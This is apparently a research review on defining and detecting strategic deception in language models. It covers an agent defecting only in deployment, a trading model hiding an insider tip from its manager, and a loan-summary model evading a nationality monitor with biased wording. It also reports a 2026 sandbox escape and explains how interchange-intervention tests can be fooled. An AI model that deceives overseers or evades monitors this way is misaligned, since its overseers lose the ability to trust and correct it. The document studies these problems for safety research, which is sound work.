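A game in the post shows what the designers hoped to gain. An agent goes through some training stages, each with an overseer, and then some deployment stages without one. It cannot tell which stage it is in. At each stage it either cooperates and moves on, or defects and stops. Defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment. With one stage of each kind, an agent that always defects earns 1, because it never gets past training. An agent that defects with probability 5/8 at each stage earns about 1.56 on average, because cooperating some of the time lets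 it reach deployment.

The LCDT agent assumes that its action has no influence on the overseer, so it has no preference among actions in training. In deployment it prefers to defect. Because it can't tell training from deployment, it always defects. The designers want this because the overseer then discovers the bad incentive during training.

LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it does not expect the request to have any effect. If its reward is a human's approval, it rates every action equally. The post suggests using such agents mainly to simulate other systems, which does not require influencing anyone.

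LCDT also needs a causal model in which the agents are labelled. A system using LCDT that modelled a person as a collection of mechanisms, none of them marked as an agent, would be free to deceive that person. LCDT cuts links to decisions, but the software-testing assistant's score depends directly on the overseer's credence, so the cut would work there only if the model treated that credence as part of the overseer's decision.

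Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried a similar cut in two small games. They trained the signaller while the target followed a fixed policy. In the war game, they removed the link between the signaller's decision and the target's during training, and the signaller learned to retreat when weak. In the second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and the target guesses it from the signaller's message. The signaller earns something when the target guesses correctly, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong guess. With the link removed, the signaller learned nothing, because it could earn anything only by influencing the target.

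Sahbane and colleagues compared this with a more selective method called shielding. The signaller starts with an honest policy and adopts a better one only if it passes a check based on Ward and colleagues' definition of deception. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, which suggests that an agent can still influence others without deceiving them. But the check runs through every possible setting of the game, which they acknowledge may be intractable in larger problems. It also requires the agents, their options and their payoffs to be written down first, which nobody can do for an ordinary conversation with a language model.

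### Four mistakes in interpreting deceptive answers

Researchers mostly have to infer the reasons for a language model's output from the output itself. In a single-author preprint, Shkolnikov describes four ways such inferences go wrong, which he calls deferred commitment, selection misattribution, utility misattribution and emergence misattribution. All his experiments use the Gemma and Qwen models from his test of Amy's knowledge. These models' weights are public, so he could read their scores for each answer before a sampling step picked one.

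Deferred commitment is the mistake of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made that choice. Shkolnikov showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. The transcript before that question was the same in every run, so the model's internal state was too, and the model could not have already made different choices in different runs.

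In another version, the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8. The models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and when asked for the value listed beside it, they were right in all 160 cases. So the models could keep to a secret choice that was in their context. When the context contained no such choice, repeated questions produced different answers, which other researchers had interpreted as a drifting belief.

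The models' explanations for their choices had the same problem. Once a sampled choice was in the transcript, the models gave reasons for it, although no reason had produced it. This could also mislead investigators studying belief variables, because a model asked afterwards what it thought its overseer believed may work out an answer on the spot.

Selection misattribution is the mistake of treating a sampled answer as the one the model preferred. Shkolnikov gave Gemma and Qwen a 20-line equipment log and asked questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Even when a model preferred the truthful answer, sampling sometimes produced the false one. The sampling rule left the false answer available in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one in five sampled answers in those cases was false.

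Utility misattribution is the most closely related to this criterion. A model may prefer a false answer because it is confused or biased towards the word "no", rather than because misleading someone would bring an advantage. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods. In the first, a trading system denies an illegal trade it has made, which can protect its gains. In the second, a system confesses to an illegal trade it has not made, which gains it nothing. If a model favours the first falsehood but not the second, the advantage probably contributes to its preference, since a merely inaccurate model should favour both or neither.

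Emergence misattribution is a mistake about where a deceptive strategy came from. A model that deceives in a new situation may be following its prompt or reproducing a pattern from its training data, and an experimenter who ignores these possibilities may conclude that the model invented the strategy.

### What changed the trading system's answers

Shkolnikov tested the last two distinctions with versions of his stock-trading scenario, in which the trading system is called Alpha. In every version, the truthful answer was that Alpha had received the merger tip before the announcement. He measured concealment as the probability of the false answer divided by the combined probability of the false and true answers.

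He kept the lie the same and changed its consequences, which differs somewhat from his proposed comparison of a useful lie with a useless one. In one version, Alpha would lose its gains if the report named a non-public source. In another, Alpha would lose them if the report did not name one. In a third, the report did not affect the gains.

The results vary a good deal in strength. The table gives the change in concealment in percentage points.

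| Change to the prompt | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy, the manager, does not know about the tip, instead of already knowing | +33 | +13 | Preregistered experiment, but the size depends heavily on the question's wording |
| Alpha's objective is to maximise returns, and concealment preserves the gains | +12 | +9 | Exploratory, positively framed questions only |
| The same objective, but concealment forfeits the gains | +3 | +4 | Exploratory, positively framed questions only |
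| The prompt adds a misleading tactic to an objective and a motive | +48 | +24 | Not preregistered |

The first row is the only good evidence that a choice depends on what the recipient knows. Its figures come from the version in which the report does not affect the gains. Shkolnikov reports that the effect was still measurable in the preregistered comparison, which covered all the versions. He gives few of the sample sizes for these experiments. The full design used 5 variants of the scenario, which is not many for an effect that varies so much with the wording of the question. A rerun of the comparison between payoffs used 24.

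Even if the effect is real, it does not show that the models chose their answers to mislead Amy. The knowledge rule from the software-testing example, which is to conceal a fact from anyone who does not already know it, would produce the same result without predicting anything. The report did not affect the gains, so the models had no financial reason to mislead her, although in the scenario management would not approve of trading on the tip.

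The experiments on advantage were meant to establish this missing link, but they mostly failed. Shkolnikov checked whether the models understood the payoff rules by asking, for instance, whether naming the source would make the position lose its gains. The models did not answer well enough in the versions that mattered, so he does not count the comparison between payoffs as evidence that the models responded to the advantage of lying.

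The profit-maximising objective has the same problem, since its effect is measured across those versions. If the models had been pursuing Alpha's profits, the objective should have reduced concealment when concealment was costly. Instead, it increased concealment slightly. The increase was smaller than when concealment was profitable, as one would expect if the models took some account of profit, but the failed checks make this hard to interpret.

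In a further exploratory test, Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha was fictional and that they had their own separate score. The models' own score shifted concealment by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, while Alpha's gains shifted it by only 1 and 3. Both objectives came from the prompt, so the result shows which instruction had more influence, not that either model had an objective of its own.

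Shkolnikov's last experiment could have come closest to showing that a model chooses an output for its effect on someone's belief. It varied what Amy's own records showed and whether she would read the report. A report that nobody reads cannot change anyone's belief, so a model that conceals the tip to keep Amy ignorant has no reason to leave it out of an unread report. Varying whether she reads it also avoids repeating the tip, which was a weakness of telling the model that Amy already knew. But the first run failed its checks, and after revisions the models still did not process the condition in which Amy had partial records as intended. The experiment therefore did not establish that a change in Amy's beliefs explains the effect of her knowledge.

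### Where the strategy came from

To study where the strategy came from, Shkolnikov used three prompts. The first only identified the model as Alpha. The second added an instruction to preserve the position's gains and an explanation that naming a non-public source would forfeit them. The third also supplied the tactic of telling Amy that the trade came from public analysis and leaving out the source.

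Adding the tactic increased concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with the second prompt. When the models reasoned before answering, their reasoning usually contained the answer, which contaminated the measurement. After Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before the answer appeared, the differences were about 36 and 29 points.

An objective and a motive therefore produced less concealment than an explicit instruction did. This is not very surprising, and Shkolnikov does not conclude that models cannot work out deceptive strategies. Any concealment under the first two prompts might also have come from patterns in the training data. He thinks the same behaviour is always compatible with an objective that came entirely from outside the model, and he knows of no experiment that rules this out.

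He applies the same reasoning to the July 2026 incident, in which AI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the environment meant to isolate them and compromised outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The task prompt gave the models their objective, and the surrounding software kept running them until they met a stopping condition. He considers the incident strong evidence of dangerous capabilities, but not of malicious or deceptive agency.

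The criterion applies regardless of the answer to this question, because it allows the objective to come from outside the model. The second prompt is the most interesting of the three for the criterion, because it gives the model only an objective and a motive. The model must find the strategy itself, and one way to do that is to predict what Amy will conclude. The third prompt makes such a prediction unnecessary. But none of the prompts specified what Amy already knew. Varying her knowledge under the second and third prompts would help to show whether models use it more when they have to devise the strategy themselves.

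### Finding the belief behind the choice

All these experiments change the prompt and measure the answer, so they don't identify what carries the effect of Amy's knowledge through the model. It might be a belief variable, a state that encodes that the prompt has mentioned the tip twice, or a learned association between informed managers and frank reports.

The closest evidence that Thormann discusses comes from Yang, Sun and Buzsaki, who instructed a range of models either to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. In models capable of lying, the activations for true and false statements swapped places in the last layers when the instruction was to lie. Replacing these activations with ones from honest runs made the answers honest. This suggests that a model's information about what is true and its instruction to lie are separate states that combine to produce the answer,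 as belief-like and desire-like states should. But a model told to lie only has to reverse the truth, which it can do without using any information about what the listener believes or whether they will be convinced.

Thormann's proposed probe experiment would look for the missing state. Before interfering with the activations that represent another agent acquiring a belief, the researcher would check whether this representation is active at the last token of the model's own deceptive answers. If it is, the model probably represents the effect of what it has just said.

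Interfering with a model can make it worse at deceiving by damaging it, so the researcher would also have to check that the model could still answer other questions. Shkolnikov's prompts would allow a more specific test. The base input would be a prompt in which Amy does not know about the tip, and the source input would be one in which she does. Swapping the suspected belief variable should reduce concealment as much as changing the prompt does, which for Gemma was 59 points with positively framed questions. If the swap reduced it by only 20 points, the variable would account for about a third of the effect.

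A second source input should mention the tip just as often but leave Amy unaware of it. Swapping in the same activations from that run should make no difference. If it does, the activations carry the reminder of the tip rather than Amy's knowledge of it.

To test whether the model chooses its output for its effect on Amy's belief, an experiment would need a source run in which Amy is just as unaware of the tip but will never read the report. Her current belief is the same in both runs, so swapping the variable for it should change nothing. If the model conceals the tip to keep her from learning of it, swapping the variable for her predicted belief should reduce concealment. This test only makes sense for a model whose answers depend on whether Amy will read the report, and Shkolnikov's follow-up did not establish that for Gemma or Qwen.

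## The argument for requiring a belief model, and the objections

Finding a predicted belief inside a network would take a great deal of work, whereas a definition based on what a system does to people's beliefs would be much easier to apply. The argument that the inner state is worth looking for has four premises:

1. Deception differs from error, accident and reflex.
2. The difference lies in why the system selected its output.
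3. A system selects an output in order to mislead someone only if the selection depends on a state that stands for that person's belief.
4. Whether a network has such a state, and whether the state does this work, is a question about which algorithm the network implements.

If the premises are true, nobody can establish that a network deceives unless they learn something about its algorithm. The third premise is the hardest to defend, because many animals mislead others but, as far as anyone can tell, have no idea what those others believe.

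### Honest mistakes

Behavioural definitions, which don't refer to belief-like or desire-like states in the deceiver, tend to count honest mistakes as deception. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Conditions are semi-ideal when she has all the available information relevant to the question and enough time to think it over.

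Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, sets a minimal condition for the capacity to deceive. The system must be able to produce behaviour that causes false beliefs, or failures to acquire true ones. The behaviour must also occur, in the words Thormann quotes, "because the occurrence of these false beliefs is conducive to the entity's goals". Dung attributes a goal to a system whenever this helps explain or predict its behaviour, so the goal need not be a state involved in choosing an action.

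Thormann tests both definitions on a story about Mary, whose phone shows the wrong date. It is Monday, but she tells John to hurry or they will be late for the Tuesday seminar. John laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday. Most people would say that Mary made a mistake. But she moved John away from the belief he would have held if he had known the date, and she did it because his agreeing would stop the mockery. Her behaviour therefore fits both definitions.

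Dung could answer that Mary gains nothing from the falsity of John's belief, since she would have been spared just as well if John had believed it was Tuesday and been right. But the same is true of most liars. A bluffing poker player, for example, would be at least as happy to hold the strong hand.

Thormann's other case concerns a language model. Suppose there is no seahorse emoji, but several internet forums claim there is one. A model trained on those forums represents the claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks about the emoji, the model answers that it exists and links to a forum post, which convinces the user. If the model has the goal of pleasing users, and users like being given sources, this answer also fits both definitions, even though it agrees with the model's own information.

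Thormann claims that neither definition extends to strategic deception, but does not present these cases as refutations. Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, and Dung was defining a minimal capacity. Dung also agrees that if a system has beliefs, whether it deceives depends more on those beliefs than on whether the target's false belief serves the system's goals.

The two cases support the separate requirement that a deceiver not be acting in good faith, but they give no reason to require a model of the recipient's beliefs. Mary knows what John thinks, expects the phone to change his mind, and shows it to him for that reason, so she meets all three conditions of the criterion. She is innocent because she doesn't know that the date is wrong. The seahorse model likewise has no record that its claim is false.

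Even a definition designed to avoid inner states may need to refer to one to handle mistakes. In *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) offer a definition that they call functional and intend to apply whether or not a system has anything like a mind. They count a signal as deceptive if it leads the recipient to a belief on which the recipient rationally acts, the action benefits or could benefit the sender, and the belief conflicts with the sender's own. Mary and John agree about the date, so this definition correctly doesn't count her mistake as deception, but it relies on the sender's belief, which is an inner state.

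### The case for judging by effects

Tarsney deliberately leaves mental states out of the definition of deception, partly because it is hard to establish which ones, if any, an AI system has. We can't always rely on the intentions of the people involved either, because when a model invents a slanderous falsehood about someone, its developers and users may not have wanted to deceive anybody. Tarsney's main concern is the effect on the audience. If a system can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician, "it poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head".

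His definition also covers misleading statements that are true. One of his examples is a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will. His standard is what a person would endorse, rather than what is true, so a system that hid evidence about vaccine side effects to promote people's justified trust in vaccines would still count as deceptive. The criterion is harder to apply here because the belief that the system promotes is true. One would have to point instead to what the system concealed.

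Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, also define deception with risk in mind. They define it as the systematic production of false beliefs in others in pursuit of something other than the truth, and they do not require the deceiver to have literal beliefs or goals. The word "systematic" probably excludes Mary, who made one mistake, but it might not exclude a model that repeated the seahorse claim to everyone who asked because users liked confident answers.

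Auditors have another reason to leave intent out of the definition. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, treats deception as material misrepresentation in conversation. The auditor compares what the system tells the user with a fixed set of facts, documents and records. Auditors could not use a narrower definition that required strategy, because they cannot determine intent from a transcript. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* similarly proposes regulating research on deceptive algorithms by what the algorithms could do, as biosafety levels do for pathogens, whatever the researchers intend.

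These are good reasons for a regulator to judge a system by the harm it does, but they are less helpful for predicting what a system will do next. Tarsney concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that a system that intends to deceive may have deceptive effects in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not. Thormann's reply centres on this point. He accepts Tarsney's remark about danger but argues that a definition based on belief-like and desire-like states identifies the dangerous systems with fewer false alarms.

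Smith and colleagues add that developers can measure sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, from what the chatbots write, and can probably train much of it away. A system that deceived strategically and knew it was being tested might interfere with the measurement itself, so finding out about its internal states would be much more useful.

Dung's full account allows for such differences by describing each system that meets the minimal condition along five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. Explicitness concerns whether the system has explicit internal representations, so the criterion's threshold becomes a matter of degree in Dung's account. Thormann, by contrast, thinks that the capacity for strategic deception marks a difference in kind. Dung's profile may be more useful than a yes-or-no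 classification for comparing the risks of many systems.

### Knowing that a statement is false

A much simpler rule, that a system deceives when it asserts something it represents as false, would exclude both Mary and the seahorse model. Under this rule, deception would differ from error in what the system knows, and nobody would need to ask why it selected its output. Smith and colleagues discuss known falsehoods as an alternative target for detectors, partly because they are presumably easier to elicit from a model than strategic deception.

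Asserting a falsehood is neither necessary for deception, as Tarsney's politician shows, nor sufficient, as actors show. Smith and colleagues describe an intermediate case involving the language model Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that the right answer would help the user make a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that it had done so deliberately to frustrate the user's plan.

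Smith and colleagues think that Gemma was probably combining a refusal with the instruction to answer in one letter, since a system that wanted the user to believe the wrong answer would be unlikely to announce what it was doing. They allow that it may have been trying to deceive the user and failed to keep quiet about it. On either interpretation, the purpose of the wrong answer is what matters. This supports the second premise in a way that Mary's case does not.

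One can look for a purpose without examining the system's internals. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) call a system strategically deceptive if it can produce true output when instructed or given an incentive to do so, but produces deceptive output when the incentives favour that. An experimenter can test for this by changing the incentives. The definition also excludes hallucinations, the incidental falsehoods that language models produce whether or not they gain anything. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their definition is broader than the ordinary one, which requires an intent to deceive. Theirs would probably include a dog that has learned to fake a limp only when food is around.

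### Deceiving without a model of anyone

A threatened opossum goes limp and appears to be dead. If this helped opossums survive by misleading predators, evolution favoured the behaviour because it was misleading. But the opossum may have no idea what a predator thinks.

Functional accounts of deception suit such cases. The philosophers Artiga and Paternotte proposed one in 2018, and *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* applies the approach to people, arguing that their behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. On a common view, the function of a behaviour is the effect for which evolution, learning or design selected it. Function can then replace intention, which philosophers usually use to distinguish deception from accidental misleading. If someone behaves in a certain way because it misleads people, misleading them is not an accident, even if nobody intended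 it.

This is a serious objection to the third premise because it shows that the phrase "why the system selected its output" is ambiguous. Evolution selected the opossum's habit of playing dead for its effect on predators, but an individual opossum need not compare what the predator would think if the opossum ran with what it would think if the opossum lay still. Only such a comparison would require a state that represents the predator's belief. The premise is true of the selection a system makes when it acts, but not of the selection that shaped the system.

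Training can shape a network in much the same way. In one well-known method, a network called a generator produces images, and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training rewards the generator when the second network mistakes its images for real ones, so its function is plainly to mislead. But the finished generator never decides whether to mislead. Smith and colleagues compare it to a stick insect, whose body deceives predators whatever the insect does.

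Sycophancy may have a similar origin, because user ratings can train a model to agree with users even when they are wrong. Thormann notes that behavioural definitions can count this as deception. It is harder to say whether a functional account does. The opossum's trick works only if the predator takes it for dead, whereas agreement pleases users whether or not they are right. Training may have selected agreement because it pleases people, and the false beliefs may be a by-product.

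Smith and colleagues describe a less obvious case from other researchers' work. A model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training data rewarded bias against applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which influenced the decision without alerting the monitor.

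On a functional account, this looks like deception of the monitor. Under the criterion, it depends on whether the model represents what the monitor will conclude. Smith and colleagues think a habit of harsher description is more likely in such a narrow task, but they would want to investigate further before deciding. One could start by replacing the monitor with one that looks for harsh language. A model that was predicting the monitor's conclusions, and had some information about the change, should alter its summaries, while a model with only the habit would continue as before.

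Some informal evidence suggests that much apparent dishonesty in language models is habitual. According to *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, models that oversell their work act embarrassed when someone points it out, and then do it again. People would more often become defensive or try to cover it up. The post suggests that the models lack a coherent motive that would connect one misrepresentation to the next.

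### Could reflexes do the same job?

One can call the opossum deceptive and still think that systems that model their recipients belong in a separate category. Thormann separates them because they are more flexible. He compares two imaginary systems that both produce false beliefs. System A is capable of strategic deception, while system B meets only the behavioural definitions. System A can adapt to the recipient's background beliefs, access to evidence and ways of drawing conclusions, so it is more likely to succeed with someone new.

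System B probably cannot do this. If it could, information about the recipient would have to reach its outputs through internal states. Thormann argues that it would be a huge coincidence if states that carried this information so reliably had not been selected to carry it, and that if they had been, they would be belief-like states.

This reply works well against a single reflex, but it is less clear that it works against a very large number of them, which is roughly what a language model might have acquired from reading about people who mislead one another. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores a response for every possible input. Smith and colleagues use it as an example of a system where searching the internals would not reveal a mechanism for deception, because they contain only a list. They add that nobody could build one. Such a table for GPT-3, a language model from 2020,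 would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A smaller calculation shows why a large stock of reflexes is hard to maintain. Suppose that whether an overseer knows about the failed software tests depends on 20 things she may or may not have read or heard. A separate reflex for each combination would require 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, and 30 such things would require about a billion. Training could cover only some of these combinations. To handle the rest, the network would need a way to combine the evidence, such as adding up how strongly each item suggests that she knows. But such a running total resembles Whiten's intervening variable and is close to being a belief variable.

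The reply has two weaknesses, though. First, real situations are not spread evenly over all the combinations, and a few hundred common ones might account for nearly everything a model encounters. A set of reflexes could then look flexible in almost any test, and could do a good deal of harm before it encountered an overseer it was not prepared for. Second, Smith and colleagues note that one can imagine systems that partly resemble a lookup table.

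The other difficulty is that the running total could determine the report directly, in which case the network would be following something like the knowledge rule in the software-testing example. Such flexibility is evidence for a belief variable but not for a predicted belief. Better evidence would come from recipients who interpret the same words in unusual ways. Trofim expects Pavel to lie, so Pavel can mislead him by telling the truth. If a system told the truth to recipients like Trofim and lied to everyone else, including people it never encountered in training, its behavior would be very hard to explain without predicted beliefs.

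Flexibility therefore makes the third premise probable for systems that can mislead unfamiliar recipients in unfamiliar ways. Some misleading systems may still lack a belief variable, and a defender of the criterion has to accept that it will exclude some harmful ones.

### Beliefs with no location

If a system responds to recipients as flexibly as Thormann's system A, the fourth premise implies that the algorithm it implements should contain a representation of their beliefs. Smith and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. A chess program that searches through possible continuations may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and its opponents can learn to expect them. But the program need not contain anything that corresponds to the idea of a discovered attack, because the search may arrive at each one independently. Smith and colleagues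 call such regularities tacit representations.

A model might deceive in a similar way, by simulating the conversation likely to follow each possible report and choosing the report whose conversation ends best. It might have no state that means "the manager thinks the trade was clean", only a simulated manager who thanks it and asks no more questions. Most people would still say that it deceived the real manager.

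The criterion can accommodate some of these systems. Constructive abstraction lets a variable correspond to a large group of activations spread over many steps, so the belief variable might be whatever part of the imagined manager depends on what she has read. An experimenter could take that part from a run in which she knew about the tip, insert it into a run in which she didn't, and see whether the model chose a franker report. Similarly, a simple chess program ends its search with a score for each move, and an experimenter can swap those scores even though no single state contains the reasons for them.

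Angelou and Smith's example of a tacit pattern also leaves some room for this reply. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. The rules don't mention gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, but one can still point to a glider and remove it. Something missing from a system's basic rules may therefore be easy to find once the system is running.

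The reply fails if no grouping of activations works, for example because the model arrives at each misleading report by a different route. The criterion would then wrongly classify such a model as not deceptive. One comment on *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* suggests that looking for such a state in a part of the model would in that case be a category mistake, since the model as a whole implements it. The discussion there also makes clear that the post is not meant to call interpretability research hopeless, and that the relation between such states and algorithms is a matter for investigation. Smith and colleagues do not find the chess mechanism very plausible for language models, but they think models that reasoned at length in their activations, instead of in text, might come closer to it.

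### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists such as Davidson, Lewis and Dennett would object to the fourth premise even if every deceiver had a suitable internal state. Like Smith and colleagues, they hold that an agent has whatever beliefs best explain or predict what we observe about it. By contrast, representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske identify a belief with an internal representation that plays a certain role.

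On a version of interpretationism that considers only behaviour, two systems that would behave identically in every possible situation have the same beliefs, whatever algorithms they use. If one of them deceives, so does the other, even if the other is an impossibly large lookup table.

Some interpretationists consider more than behaviour. Thormann reports that the philosopher David Chalmers describes a computational version of interpretationism, in which the observations to be explained include the system's inner states and mechanisms. Someone who held this view could treat a successful swap as one of the facts that a good interpretation has to fit.

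Those who consider only behaviour still need evidence about situations that nobody has observed, especially for deception, because a skilled deceiver behaves honestly whenever it expects to be checked. Thormann quotes Jermyn (2022), who argues that beyond a certain level of deceptive ability "we should stop trusting the results of behavioral experiments" whatever they show. Internal evidence could then help to predict what the system would do when unobserved. An interpretationist can therefore accept the swaps as evidence without accepting that they define what it is to have the belief.

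Beliefs may also not be definite enough to serve as variables. Smith and colleagues consider someone who arrives at work and realises that they have left their keycard at home. The person's behaviour would fit many different beliefs about where the card is, such as on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket, and there may be no fact about which one they hold.

This is less of a problem for the criterion than for a full theory of belief, because a high-level model only needs to distinguish the values that lead to different outputs. If a trading model would write the same report whether its manager thinks the tip came from a lawyer or from a banker, the belief variable can have the same value in both cases. The experimenter does not have to decide which of the two beliefs the model attributes to the manager.

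### Playing a deceitful character

The argument so far concerns whether a deceiver must have a belief model. A separate question is whether every system that has one and uses it as the criterion describes is a deceiver. Role-play is the most troublesome case, because many deception experiments have a model play a part.

Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models. The model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows there has been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was entirely secure, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini took the situation to be real.

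They asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in ordinary use. The larger and newer models found most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. It nearly always dropped the character when told it could stop role-playing. These questions may have drawn its attention to the fiction, so its answers do not establish what it was representing when it wrote the reply.

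To write a convincing lie for the agent, a model might well represent what the President believes and choose a line that will reassure him. Its belief variable and predicted belief would then both affect its output, but they would be about the President, a character in a story. The criterion concerns the overseer, the person who receives the output. Here that is the user, who typed the prompt and already knows about the breach. A novelist does not deceive readers by writing dialogue for a liar, and the model likewise does not meet the criterion unless it also chooses its words for their effect on the user.

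An experimenter who finds a belief variable still has to establish whose belief it represents. In the MASK case, one could separately vary what the prompt says about the President's knowledge and what it suggests about the user's. If the variable changes only with the President's knowledge, it represents the beliefs of a character in the story, not the user's.

This is harder when the character's victim and the real recipient are the same person. Suppose a company names a model Alpha and has it report to Amy, a real manager. The model treats the exchange as fiction and writes the lie Alpha would tell, and Amy believes it. An actor who wandered off the stage and kept performing, thinking everyone he met was in the cast, would not intend to deceive anyone, so on the traditional definition he would not be deceiving them.

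Thormann mentions a proposal to treat the model like this actor and attribute the beliefs and desires to the character it plays rather than to the model itself. Dung and Thormann (2026) place this kind of question in a wider dispute about whether mental states explain what language models can do. Those they call inflationists hold that such states play a key role.

We can apply the criterion without settling that dispute, because it concerns what the network computes. If the state that affects the report changes with the emails the real Amy has opened, it represents her belief in the sense the criterion requires, even if the model would describe her as a character. For safety purposes, there is good reason to count this as deception, because the mechanism can adapt its lies to what Amy knows and would work on her just as well if the model represented her as real. For a court deciding whether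 anyone was to blame, it might also matter that the model treated her as fictional.

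## How an interchange test can be passed without the algorithm being there

The argument for requiring a belief model depends on experiments being able to establish which algorithm a network implements. The main evidence comes from activation swaps. Distributed alignment search chooses where to make them by looking for a way to read the activations that makes the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts. With enough freedom, this search can succeed even in a network that does not use the algorithm, so an honest assistant could get a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the deceptive algorithm.

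### A map for every algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* works out what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Its theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an infinite one, as all strings of text do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, so every layer retains all the information in the input.
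3. In every layer, there is some pattern of activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one left over in each layer.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same outputs when nobody intervenes.

The paper proves that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a language model may be unable to give certain tokens the highest probability, but this seems rare in practice.

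Given these assumptions, any algorithm counts as an abstraction of any network, at least for swaps between real inputs. The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. It gives each pattern of activations that can reach the layer a new code, a list of numbers in which every single number identifies the whole pattern. There are always enough real numbers to do this.
2. It assigns one of these numbers to a variable of the algorithm. Since the number identifies the input, it also determines the variable's value. The remaining numbers identify the input equally well.
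3. A swap combines one number from the source with the remaining numbers from the base. The result identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output after the swap.
4. If no ordinary run produces this combination, the map is free to decode it as any unused pattern of activations. It picks one that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts.

In the addition example, the map would decode the combination of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) as some pattern that makes the network output 12, as the algorithm predicts. The network would not have to add 9 and 3, because the person who built the map already did.

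This matters for deception because an honest software-testing assistant could pass the test. Suppose an experimenter uses only software that passed its tests, and only overseers who either know nothing about the result (b = 0.5) or are already convinced that it was a pass (b = 1). The honest assistant and the deceptive algorithm will both always report "passed". Since they agree on every ordinary input, there is a map under which the honest assistant implements the deceptive algorithm, if the other assumptions hold. It would even pass the swap that earlier seemed to offer the best evidence, in which inserting a predicted belief from a b = 1 run changes the report to "failed".

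By the same theorem, a deceptive assistant could pass an interchange test for the honest algorithm. Suppose the experimenter adds runs in which the tests failed and the overseer knows it. The assistant admits the failure in these runs, so all its reports match those of an honest reporter that reads the test result. The overseer knows of a failure in exactly the runs where there was one, so swapping the assistant's belief variable has the effect that the honest algorithm predicts for swapping the test result. The experimenter doesn't even need an unusual map in this case.

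The honest assistant does not meet the theorem's fifth assumption. When the tests have failed and the overseer knows nothing, the assistant reports "failed" and the deceptive algorithm reports "passed". The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but an experimenter who looks only at IIA may not notice the difference.

### Untrained models with perfect scores

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether training would find one, the researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's single intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The researchers tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. For the map, they trained a small reversible neural network with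 two passes over a million swaps.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but the map reached 100 per cent IIA on models of every size before training, when their weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to answer correctly after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was close to perfect only at the end of training.

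These untrained models get the task wrong, so they do not meet the fifth assumption. They can still score well because IIA measures only what happens after a swap. Swapping an input with itself would leave the wrong answer in place, but a large random sample contains few such pairs. An honest assistant might therefore get a high IIA on the deceptive algorithm even on inputs where its report would differ from the algorithm's.

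In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to use a known algorithm. Let A, B and C each be true if a given pair of items matches. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "A or C", then checks whether B is also true. The two are logically equivalent, so they always give the same answer.

With a linear map, a network trained to use the first algorithm had almost perfect IIA on that algorithm and about 75 per cent on the second, at the layer where the researchers had built in the first. A network trained to use the second had almost perfect IIA on the second and about 65 per cent on the first. With the more complex map, both networks scored almost perfectly on both algorithms, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm a network used.

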